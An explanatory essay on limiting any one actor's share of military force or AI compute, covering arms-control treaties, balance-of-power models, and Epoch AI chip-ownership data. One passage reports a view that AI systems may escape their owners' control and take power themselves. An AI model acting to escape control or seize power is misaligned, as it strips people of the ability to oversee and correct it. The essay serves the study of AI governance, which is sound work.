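# Limiting how much military and computing power one actor may hold

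## What it means to limit one actor's power

In November 1990 the members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons they could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Under Article VI, according to a summary by NTI, an American non-profit that follows arms control, no single country could hold more than about a third of the weapons in the area. FCDO (1993), the British foreign ministry's printing of the treaty, gives a total limit of 40,000 battle tanks for all members, so one country could hold roughly 13,300, a limit that in 1990 affected only the Soviet army.

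Some people now propose rules of this type for artificial intelligence (AI), and for the armed force and wealth that AI may bring. In the simplest version, no state, company or person may hold more than a set share of the world's military force, AI computing power or resources, and anyone who exceeds that share must give some of what they hold to others. This version combines several rules that work quite differently.

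### Shares, amounts, ratios and transfers

The one-third rule is a share limit, which caps the fraction of a total that one actor may hold. An actor here is whoever the limit applies to, such as a state, an alliance, a company with all it controls, or one person in command. The CFE Treaty also contained absolute limits, which cap an amount regardless of what others hold. It allowed each alliance 20,000 battle tanks, with no more than 16,500 of them in active units. A ratio limit fixes the holdings of named actors relative to one another. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, set a 5:5:3 ratio for the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan.

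These rules have different effects once other actors start building. Let h be what one actor holds, R what everyone else holds together, and s the permitted share. The rule h/(h + R) ≤ s is equivalent to h ≤ sR/(1 − s). If s is one third, an actor may hold at most half as much as all the others combined. If the others double their stock, the actor's ceiling also doubles. If they disarm, the actor can end up in breach without having bought anything. An absolute limit does not change in either case. A ratio limit does not cover countries that never signed.

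The CFE negotiators avoided a moving ceiling by fixing the total first, so a limit of one third of 40,000 stayed constant. Nobody has fixed a total for AI chips, and the world's stock keeps growing, so a share limit on chips would shift with every new data centre, including those of rivals.

A transfer rule requires a stronger actor to give money, technology, computing power or ownership to weaker ones or to the public. It can stand alone or serve as a way to meet a share limit. Suppose one company holds 60 of the world's 100 units of computing power and four others hold 10 each. To get down to a third, the company could scrap 40 units and keep 20 out of 60, or it could give about 27 units to the other four and keep 33 out of 100. Giving units away destroys nothing and leaves the company with more computing power than scrapping them would, but it also strengthens the company's competitors,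 which is much harder to ask for.

Most versions of the idea that concern AI depend on computing power, which the industry calls compute. The term covers both the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they do. Training a model takes compute, and running it takes more for every answer and every copy. An actor with twice the chips can therefore run roughly twice as many copies of the same system. Frontier developers are the companies that build some of the most capable AI models in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

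Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Chips and tanks are only means to power in this sense. Because inspectors can't count power itself, anyone who writes a limit has to pick something they can count and trust that it tracks power. Most of these rules are meant to prevent a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others together.

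### The people whom rulers and owners have needed

The present case for limits starts from the old observation that nobody has ever ruled alone. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Company heads have depended on boards and senior executives. Ordinary people have also had leverage, because rulers and owners wanted their labour, purchases, military service and cooperation with the law.

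*Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. Somebody had to persuade each of those people that the work was good, or at least tolerable. An actor that could do the same things with AI systems would need to persuade far fewer people.

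If AI could replace the people a government relies on, those people would have less power over it. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, strikes and civil disobedience might stop working after a coup because the new rulers could replace the strikers, and even their own loyal supporters, with AI. Citizens could also lose power without a coup. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and content, since such citizens work better, pay more tax and rebel less. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies came to supply most government revenue. Elections might continue, but citizens would have much less leverage to back them up.

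Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described the extreme case of this argument in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. People's political power nominally comes from the vote, he said, but in practice it often comes from their money, their freedom to leave, and what they contribute to the economy and the army. Without those contributions, he argued, citizens become "mouths to feed", and if AI systems run nearly the whole economy and also do the fighting, "whoever controls the AIs controls everything". On this view, an actor's share of AI would gradually become its share of power in general, so limiting its AI would limit its overall power, not just its position in one industry.

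Researchers have recently tried to map how one actor could gain so much power. Stead and Hobbs count a case as extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, the group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or undo it. The power could come from owning the chips or from having better models, which the actor might build up slowly, gain suddenly once AI begins to improve AI, or steal. It could also come from combining ordinary AI with something the actor already has, such as a secret police. 80,000 Hours sorts the later stages into seizing existing institutions, gaining so much wealth that institutions stop mattering, and damaging people's ability to see what is going on. The experts it consulted disagree about which matters most.

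A share limit addresses only some of these routes. It applies directly to a company or state that is pulling ahead of the rest in chips or models. It does very little about a government that has 2 per cent of the world's compute and firmly controls its own police, because its power is overwhelming at home even though its share of the world total is small. The choice of total therefore matters as much as the choice of fraction. A limit of one third must specify what is being counted and within which borders.

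The argument assumes that whoever owns the AI systems can make them obey, which Kokotajlo doubts. In the same interview he said that nobody really controls AI systems now, and that under race conditions a loss of control is more likely than not. In that case power would pass to the systems, and it would matter much less how ownership was divided. The argument is also about what happens "in the limit". Kokotajlo described the AI of mid-2026 as very far from able to win a civil war or carry out a coup, though he expected systems that could within a couple of years on the present course. Until then an owner of AI still needs people to make the chips, supply the electricity and keep the machines running, and those people can refuse. Nobody knows how long that will last, but the argument doesn't depend on full automation. It applies once AI can replace the particular people who would otherwise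 have refused.

Limiting one actor's power also does not necessarily spread power widely. Three actors with a third each would satisfy a one-third limit and leave everyone else with nothing. Kokotajlo raised this problem himself, describing "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" who get together. His answer is to add two measures. Companies would be open about how they train their models, so that outsiders can see what values and loyalties have gone into them, and citizens would receive payments from the proceeds of AI. He conceded that his team's proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, one of the most detailed in the field, would leave power less concentrated than the alternatives the team considered, but not necessarily less concentrated than it is today.

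### Limiting the actor and limiting the technology

The proposals that made news in late 2026 would limit AI's capability rather than one actor's power. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could rise over time. In a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman tied the increases to growing confidence in safety measures and to the growth of human capabilities.

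In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on the same day as the OpenAI post and turned the call into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with the access of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), while Anthropic has begun with a voluntary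 14.

Two older ideas, pauses and training thresholds, also limit the technology by governing how capable a model may become, or how quickly. A pause stops the development of stronger models for a time. A training threshold forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of computation, or requires permission for them. A limit on the actor instead governs how much military or computing power one owner may have.

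Even if every country adopted a ceiling on capability and every company obeyed it, one company could still buy up its rivals and end up with nine-tenths of the world's AI chips. Its models would be no more capable than the law allows, but it would run nine times as many copies as everyone else combined, in offices, factories and perhaps armies. If models at the permitted level are good enough to replace workers and soldiers, then even though this company has broken no rule, the argument about lost human cooperation applies to it.

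Three states with equal shares of military and computing power could race one another to build systems that none of them can control, and a limit on each state's share would give no grounds for objecting.

The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse because both may count compute. A training threshold applies to the computation used to train one model, while a share limit applies to the chips one owner holds. A rich developer could legally train ten models just under the threshold, and a developer with very few chips could exceed it by running them for long enough. Kokotajlo's plan treats the two separately. Everyone would publish their training research, so the United States would give up its lead in methods and Chinese models could become about as good as American ones. But the United States would keep its lead in compute, and the agreement would lock in some of that lead.

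When the leaders slow down, the followers have time to catch up. Kokotajlo relies on this for diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who have it first to others. This is plausible because the gaps are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. But a follower with a model of similar quality still doesn't have the leader's data centres, customers or army.

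### The view that power disperses without a ceiling

Many people think actors' power needs no ceiling because competition and law already limit it. The OpenAI post calls for limits on capability, but on commercial matters it argues that competition among companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". 80,000 Hours is very worried about concentration but presents the facts on the other side fairly. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1 per cent, and more than two billion people live in electoral democracies. Rivalry between developers may keep giving customers better models. Self-improving AI may stall early, allowing developers who are behind to catch up. And the people who now hold power in governments, courts and companies have strong reasons to resist anyone who tries to take it.

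This is a serious position, and the short gaps between developers support it. The income figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe a world that runs on human labour, and the dispute is over what happens when it no longer does. AI's inputs are already far less evenly spread than income. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together account for over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A three-month lead between developers matters little while three months of work produce only a slightly better model. If AI takes over the research and three months bring progress that used to take years, the leading company may be out of reach before a competitor or a court can respond.

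## How large a share is too large

The natural first answer is half. In theory, an actor that holds more than half of whatever wins wars has a decisive advantage, because it can defeat all the others even if they unite against it. An actor with a smaller share can win only if the others fail to unite.

In the 1980s several political scientists built this arithmetic into models using game theory, the mathematics of how rational rivals respond to one another. In *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1986) assumed that leaders want as many resources as they can get but also want their states to survive. They later expanded the theory into a book with Gregory Rose, *The Balance of Power* (Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, 1989). Wagner (1986) studied a similar game in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*.

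The simplest version has a fixed stock of one resource, which stands for soldiers, money and land. States want more of it, and the more a state has, the better it fights. Any coalition with more than half of the total can take everything from the other states. No court or world government enforces promises between states.

### Three states and 300 units

Suppose state A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80. No state has more than 150, half the total, so none can beat the other two together, but any two can beat the third. A and B might agree to divide C's units, 30 to A and 50 to B, which would leave each with 150.

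C can't win that war, but it can prevent it by immediately giving A 30 units. A then has its 150 without fighting and no longer needs B, and C survives with 50. C could have given units to B instead, but raising B to 150 would have taken 50, so C keeps more by giving to the state already closest to half.

The holdings are now 150, 100 and 50, and this division is stable. B and C together have exactly 150, which is not more than half, so they can't overcome A. A and B together could still defeat C, but B would be foolish to help, because if A took even one of C's units it would hold more than half and could attack B next. C has the same reason not to help A against B, and A has no reason to fight a war in which its partner keeps all the gains.

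The 30 units go from the weakest state to the strongest. A rule that makes the strong give to the weak would reverse this transfer, so self-interested states in this model would never adopt it on their own. Someone would have to impose it or offer the strong something in return.

In this model, a formal ceiling of one half would add nothing, because the other two states already have a strong incentive to stop A at 150. The model is a mathematical version of the old belief that power balances itself, and no treaty would be needed if the model described the world well.

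Equal shares are not stable either. With 100 units each, any two states can still ally against the third, which would have to give up 50 units to bring one of them to half the total. Wagner found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal, and that a system of three actors is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable.

A ceiling on each actor's share also doesn't stop actors from combining their shares. If the ceiling is a third, two actors can hold two thirds between them. The ceiling has to be a quarter to keep any two actors from exceeding half, and a sixth to keep any three from doing so. Kokotajlo imagined a dozen chief executives and three presidents getting together, and the ceiling would have to be a thirtieth to keep a group of that size from exceeding half.

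Wagner concedes that a victim would rather buy off one attacker than lose everything, but C can escape this way only if it completes the transfer to A before B has a chance to respond. Otherwise B sees that C is about to give up the 30 units and offers C an alliance, and the two of them face A with 180 units against 120. Wagner's own game doesn't allow voluntary transfers. Victims in that game can survive because the attackers distrust each other, and neither wants its partner to absorb the spoils too quickly. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible real case.

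Wagner also found that states may become less safe when they can make binding agreements, and the example suggests why. If A and B could sign an unbreakable contract to divide C, B would no longer need to fear A's growth, and C would lose its best protection. An enforcer strong enough to uphold a share limit could also uphold an agreement among strong states to divide a weaker one.

Niou and Ordeshook presented a later version of the model in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990). They concluded only that there is at least one world in which a balance of power keeps every state sovereign, and they compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

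### When half is the wrong number

In the model, a unit of strength is equally effective whoever holds it. In a real war, it may be more effective for defenders who have dug in, or for attackers who strike by surprise. Let k be how effective one unit is in the others' hands relative to one unit in the leader's. A leader with share s can beat the rest when s > k(1 − s), or equivalently when s > k/(1 + k). If k is 1, the threshold is one half. If defending makes the others' units three times as effective, k is 3 and the leader needs more than three quarters. If attacking makes the leader's units twice as effective, k is one half and the leader needs more than one third.

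The threshold also falls to one third if attackers have no advantage but only half of the others' strength turns up, because some states stay neutral and others arrive late. This roughly justifies limits like the one-third rule for European armies. If a leader could bribe or frighten more states into staying out, a third would be too much.

Nuclear weapons make a state's share of resources an even less reliable guide to whether it can conquer others. A small state that can reliably destroy a few of an attacker's cities can deter conquest with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, without needing allies to bring its side up to half. Its safety depends less on the leading power's share than on whether its own weapons would survive a first strike.

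The basic model divides a fixed total of resources. Ordeshook and colleagues extended it to cover preventive war, the costs of fighting, geography and growing resources, the last of which matters most for AI. But the stopping point at half comes from the version in which resources don't grow.

An actor that holds 40 per cent of the total will pass half within a year if it triples its holdings annually while everyone else's grow 1.5 times. It starts with 40 units against 60. After one year it has 120 against 90, or about 57 per cent, and after two years it has 360 against 135, or about 73 per cent. Inspectors who counted on the first day would have found nothing wrong, even though the actor could beat all the others together a year later.

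In this case, the ratio of the leader's holdings to everyone else's combined doubles every year. More generally, if that ratio grows by a factor of g each year and the others need T years to notice, agree and respond, the leader's share today must not exceed 1/(1 + g^T) for it to be at most half when they act.

| Leader's yearly growth factor, relative to the others' | Safe ceiling if the others respond in 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
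|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 times | 33% | 20% | 11% |

No single ceiling is safe at every growth rate. The tripling is an illustration, and no peacetime army grows that fast. With an edge of 10 per cent a year, the same actor would need more than four years to get from 40 per cent to half, which leaves time for diplomacy. But anyone setting a limit for AI has to guess how fast the leader might outgrow the others, and that guess matters more than whether the treaty sets the limit at a third or 40 per cent. Faster inspection can partly make up for not knowing the growth rate. In the bottom row, cutting the response time from two years to one raises the safe ceiling from 20 per cent to 33.

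A fast-growing actor would also have to give up much of what it had built to stay within its share. After the first year the total in the example is 210 units and 40 per cent of that is 84, so the leader would have to give away 36 of its 120 units, or scrap 60. If growth rates stayed the same, it would have to give away another 30 per cent of its holdings each year after that. Few owners would keep investing to triple their holdings on those terms, so the rule might stop the leader's growth as well as end its lead.

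### Whether a dominant power keeps the peace

One school of international relations denies that a very large share is dangerous. A. F. K. Organski wrote that a much stronger state "need not fight at all" to get its way, and that no sensible opponent would take it on (quoted in Powell 1996, *Stability and the Distribution of Power*). William Wohlforth made a related argument in 1999, that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for any rival to challenge. On this view, a limit that reduced the leader's share to match its rivals' would bring back the conditions for a great war.

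The balance-of-power school answers that a state with no equal will demand more. Powell accepts that both sides are partly right. A weaker state is readier to accept any given demand, but its rival also demands more of it. To find out which effect is stronger, Powell built a model in which two states bargain over territory. They take turns making offers, and either can attack instead of answering. Neither knows how much the other would suffer in a war. A state that offers its rival little keeps more land if the rival accepts, but risks an attack if the rival is more willing to fight than expected. It will often take some of that risk.

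Let p be the probability that one of the states would win a war, and q the share of the territory that state already holds. Powell works out a case in which each state thinks the other's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory. The probability of war is then |p − q| − |p − q|² if the gap between p and q is at most one half, and one quarter if the gap is larger.

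The risk of war depends on how far the distribution of power differs from the distribution of benefits. If one state would win nine times out of ten and already holds nine tenths of the land, neither side can gain by fighting and the risk is zero. If the two are evenly matched but one holds 70 per cent of the land, the gap is 0.2 and the risk is 0.16. These exact figures depend on convenient assumptions about costs, but the risk is lowest where power and benefits match, whatever each side believes about the other's costs, provided that neither state is risk-seeking.

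In Powell's model, limiting a state's share of power can raise the risk of war if its share of the benefits stays the same. Suppose one state has 70 per cent of both power and benefits, such as territory, trade and influence. A treaty that cuts its power to 50 per cent but leaves its benefits alone raises the risk of war from zero to 16 per cent, because the other state could now gain by fighting. A treaty that equalises power therefore has to equalise benefits too, or at least allow time for it.

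Under the same formula, letting a lead grow unchecked can raise the risk of war. Suppose everyone but the leader acts as one bloc, and each side's share of power equals its chance of winning. If the leader's share of power rises from 40 to 73 per cent in two years while its share of the benefits stays at 40 per cent, the risk of war reaches about 22 per cent. Powell's result therefore supports rules that slow sudden shifts more than it supports rules that make everyone equal.

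That application goes beyond the model, which assumes that power stays constant while the states bargain and that gaining land does not make a state stronger. When a concession does strengthen the state that receives it, the two sides face the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it. Powell also leaves out third parties, so the model has none of the coalitions on which the half-of-resources argument depends.

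The statistical studies Powell reviews have produced conflicting results. Some found that peace was more likely when power was evenly distributed, others found that it was more likely when one side was much stronger, and some found no significant relation. One found that an even distribution was safer in the nineteenth century and more dangerous in the twentieth. Powell argues that the results conflict because these studies generally measured power without accounting for how benefits were already divided, so they may have compared cases that were not alike.

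Both schools also judge arrangements by the risk of war, but limits are meant to do more than prevent war. Organski counts it as a success when a dominant state gets what it wants without fighting, which is the outcome that people who propose limits are trying to prevent. In Powell's model, there is no risk of war when one state holds nine-tenths of both power and land, but the weaker state might still prefer some danger to permanent submission. Anyone who defends a ceiling on those grounds should admit that protecting the weaker state's independence could raise the risk of war.

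### Whether AI could be decisive at all

Much of the military case for a ceiling assumes that a lead in AI could let one state impose its will on the rest. Researchers disputed this throughout 2025 and into 2026. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a strict definition of decisive advantage, under which a state can secure the outcomes it prefers through every form of power and can keep that position indefinitely. They think it is unclear whether such a position is possible, because the state would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could bear.

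A small early lead in AI might become a decisive one if AI speeds up research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites two widely read essays that examine how a nation could gain such a lead, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, and adds its own example of undersea sensing. If AI made progress in that field ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance by 2040 as much as it would in about a century at the current pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their design would be out of date before the last of them first went to sea. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find them, so a state that could find all of them at once might hope to strike first and avoid retaliation.

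The example shows how a lead in research could become a lead in war, but it is hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in national security, and none was confident they could predict how AI would change the field. The paper lists as an open question whether computing capability will become a decisive resource for national power, and the case for capping an actor's share of compute depends on the answer.

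The sceptics' main argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI far beyond human ability would probably not undo nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy or block almost every warhead on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The defender can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose its moves at random so that no intelligence can predict them. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people in the chain of command, though nuclear weapons might not be the main worry then.

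Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the doubts to ordinary war. Good opponents make themselves unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses some of the time. Germany's 1940 attack on France succeeded, but the attacking army could have been encircled, and a better planner would still have faced that risk. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led to countermeasures such as jamming and nets. A force that runs on AI would lose equipment quickly and could advance only as fast as its suppliers replaced those losses. Even after winning, it would face the problem the United States had in Afghanistan and Iraq, where superior force did not produce the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that advanced AI could make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to take, which would raise k and therefore the share an attacker needs.

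These arguments weigh heavily against the idea that the first country with a much better model could safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival soon afterwards. They give much less reason to think other countries would be safe. Most states have no nuclear weapons, as Weisiger acknowledges, and the gap between armies that use AI well and armies that don't would widen. The need for constant resupply also favours whoever has the most factories, so it limits an actor with a small share far more than one with half the world's industry. The lesson of Afghanistan and Iraq comes from occupiers who depended on soldiers and local officials, and machines might replace some of both.

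Fearon worries mainly about individuals and small groups. He thinks AI is more likely to threaten security by helping them make biological or chemical weapons, or run campaigns that destroy public trust. Such groups would hold a negligible share of the world's power, so no ceiling on an actor's share would constrain them.

Fear of a rival's decisive advantage could also cause a war, even if such an advantage is impossible. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that governments act on what they believe. If leaders think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may attack first. Patell and Guest break that fear into three beliefs: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. Leaders will be less tempted to attack if they doubt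 any of these beliefs or expect the lead to be temporary.

A ceiling could be useful even if the sceptics are right about the technology. States have less reason to suspect that a rival is about to overpower everyone if they can see that it holds a third of the world's AI chips than if they don't know how many it holds. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. If she is right, a reliable count of each actor's holdings might reassure states more than the exact level of the ceiling. Miles Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself the danger, because competitors under pressure neglect safety and security. A count would not solve that problem, and neither would a cap on shares if every competitor could keep racing beneath it.

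## Measuring an actor's share

To calculate an actor's share, an inspector needs to know how much the actor holds and how much everyone holds in total, measured in the same unit. The inspector also needs a definition of the actor, because the holdings of its subsidiaries, partners or allies may count as its own.

### Armed force

Military spending is the easiest measure to look up. In 2012, a year for which all the figures below exist, the United States accounted for about 39 per cent of the world's military spending and China for just under 10 per cent, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But a budget covers only one year, so it leaves out tanks the state bought a decade ago. Converting budgets at market exchange rates also makes a country that pays its soldiers little look weaker than it is.

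Counting equipment avoids both problems, and inspectors can do it by walking round a depot. But a count treats old and new weapons alike. The CFE Treaty defined a battle tank by its weight and its gun, so a Soviet tank designed in the 1940s used up as much of the quota as a new one. There is also no obvious way to combine counts of different weapons, such as tanks and submarines, into one total.

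The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) does combine unlike things. It comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on states and wars since 1816. The index uses a country's share of the world total in six things: population (p), urban population (u), iron and steel production (i), energy consumption (e), military spending (m) and military personnel (f). It is the plain average of the six:

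CINC = (p + u + i + e + m + f) / 6

| Share of the world total in 2012 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 39% | just under 10% |
| Aircraft carriers | about half | about 5% |
| Active soldiers | 7 to 8% | about 11% |
| CINC | 14% | 22% |

In 2012, the United States would have exceeded a one-third ceiling on spending or carriers, but no country would have exceeded the same ceiling on soldiers or on the index. If the ceiling had been 20 per cent, only the United States would have exceeded it on spending, and only China on the index.

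Much of that reversal comes from steel. China made nearly half of the world's steel in 2012, which contributed almost 8 of its 22 points. The other five components average about 17 per cent for China and between 15 and 16 for the United States. Steel was a fair guide to military strength in 1914 but is a poor one now. The index also has no component for nuclear weapons or chips.

The political scientist Michael Beckley objected in 2018 that such indices count a large population purely as an asset, although a state also has to feed and police its people. He proposed multiplying a country's income by its income per head. If two countries have equal incomes but one has five times as many people, each has 50 per cent of their combined income, but on Beckley's measure the less populous country has 83 per cent and the other 17. Each state in a negotiation would therefore have good academic grounds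 for preferring whichever measure gives it a smaller share.

### Chips

AI compute is easier to count because a few companies design nearly all the chips. The chips differ in power, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a public count by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU chip can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

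These are rated speeds, but chips also differ in memory and software, and Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training models and less so for running them. The choice of unit can matter a great deal. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. An actor might hold 30 per cent of the world's H100-equivalents, all in older chips, while everyone else's chips run agents twice as well per H100-equivalent. It would then have only about 18 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents.

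A second unit, the GPU-hour, measures how much chips are used. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that runs most AI.) A thousand chips running for 96 hours use 96,000 GPU-hours, and an idle chip uses none. A limit on holdings therefore has to count the chips themselves. A limit in GPU-hours would miss an actor that kept idle chips in reserve for a breakout, in which it leaves or cheats on an agreement and builds past the limit before others can respond.

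At the end of 2025 Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle at 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. No company would have exceeded a one-third ceiling, but if the ceiling had applied to countries, the United States would have been at more than twice the limit.

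These estimates don't fit the claim by Stead and Hobbs that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone account for over two-thirds. Meta owned about a tenth of the total, so on Epoch AI's figures the other three can't have owned much more than 60 per cent.

The figures are uncertain because owners rarely publish what they have. Nvidia discloses that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Google's TPUs, which make up most of its holdings, come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Even if every other number were exact, that interval would put Google's share between about 22 and 27 per cent.

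The world total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch's researchers found they had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the total by about 5 per cent, so correcting it raised every named owner's share by about a twentieth. Two weeks later they added an estimate of the chips smuggled into China.

Even with perfect sales records, an actor's measured share depends on whether the total includes chips that are not yet installed. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, which is 9 per cent of the chips sold, 11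 per cent of those running under the three-month assumption and 15 per cent under the six-month one. Under a ceiling of 10 per cent, OpenAI could be in breach or within the limit depending on how quickly other buyers installed their chips.

Inspectors who wanted to count the chips themselves would first have to find them. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI tracked more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, some still under construction, and that these accounted for only about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute.

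### Ownership, use and affiliation

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts chips by user instead. The last column of the table shows its estimates divided by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

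| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 | 4% |

Google looks dominant when measured by the chips it owns, but level with OpenAI when measured by the chips it uses as an AI developer, because it rents out many of its chips and uses others for search and advertising.

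An actor's measured share can depend heavily on how the rule defines the actor. Suppose a developer owns 2 per cent of the world's compute and rents another 13 per cent, and a partner that has invested in it owns another 20 per cent. The developer's share is 2 per cent if the rule counts ownership and 15 per cent if it counts use. If the rule also counts affiliates, the share is 35 per cent, which breaches a one-third limit.

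The figure of 35 per cent assumes that the developer rents from someone other than its partner. If it rents from its partner, the rented 13 per cent is already part of the partner's 20, and the affiliated total is 22 per cent. The developer could therefore get back under the limit by moving its rental contracts to its partner, without either of them giving up any chips.

A tenant who leases chips decides what they do from day to day, but the owner can refuse to renew the lease and may be able to cut the tenant off in a crisis. Counting only by ownership or only by use therefore misses one party's control. Leasing also moves compute between developers quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents owned by its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). That is nearly 2 per cent of all the compute running at the end of 2025.

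Some arrangements fit neither category. Microsoft uses its own chips to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, and OpenAI can't use those chips for research. Anthropic's cloud partners also sell access to its models, but Anthropic pays for the compute. Including or excluding such chips could change the estimates for the two developers by 10 to 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

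A limit meant to prevent a decisive advantage should probably count a chip against everyone who could direct its use or withhold it. The shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent, but this does no harm because a ceiling applies to each actor separately. It is harder to decide how much investment makes a partner an affiliate. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from both Google and Amazon, and a rule that merged all three would treat two competing cloud companies as one actor.

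Chip ownership is also an imperfect measure of the computing power available to a country. Epoch AI's figure for China includes chips that Chinese companies own, but not those they rent abroad. Chips in American companies' overseas data centres count towards the American share, even though the host governments could seize them.

### Disclosures and audits

Epoch AI has to make its estimates from outside the companies, but a regulator could require companies to report. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and that third-party auditors, ideally with government support, check the reports. Disclosure comes first because, without it, a company could evade almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

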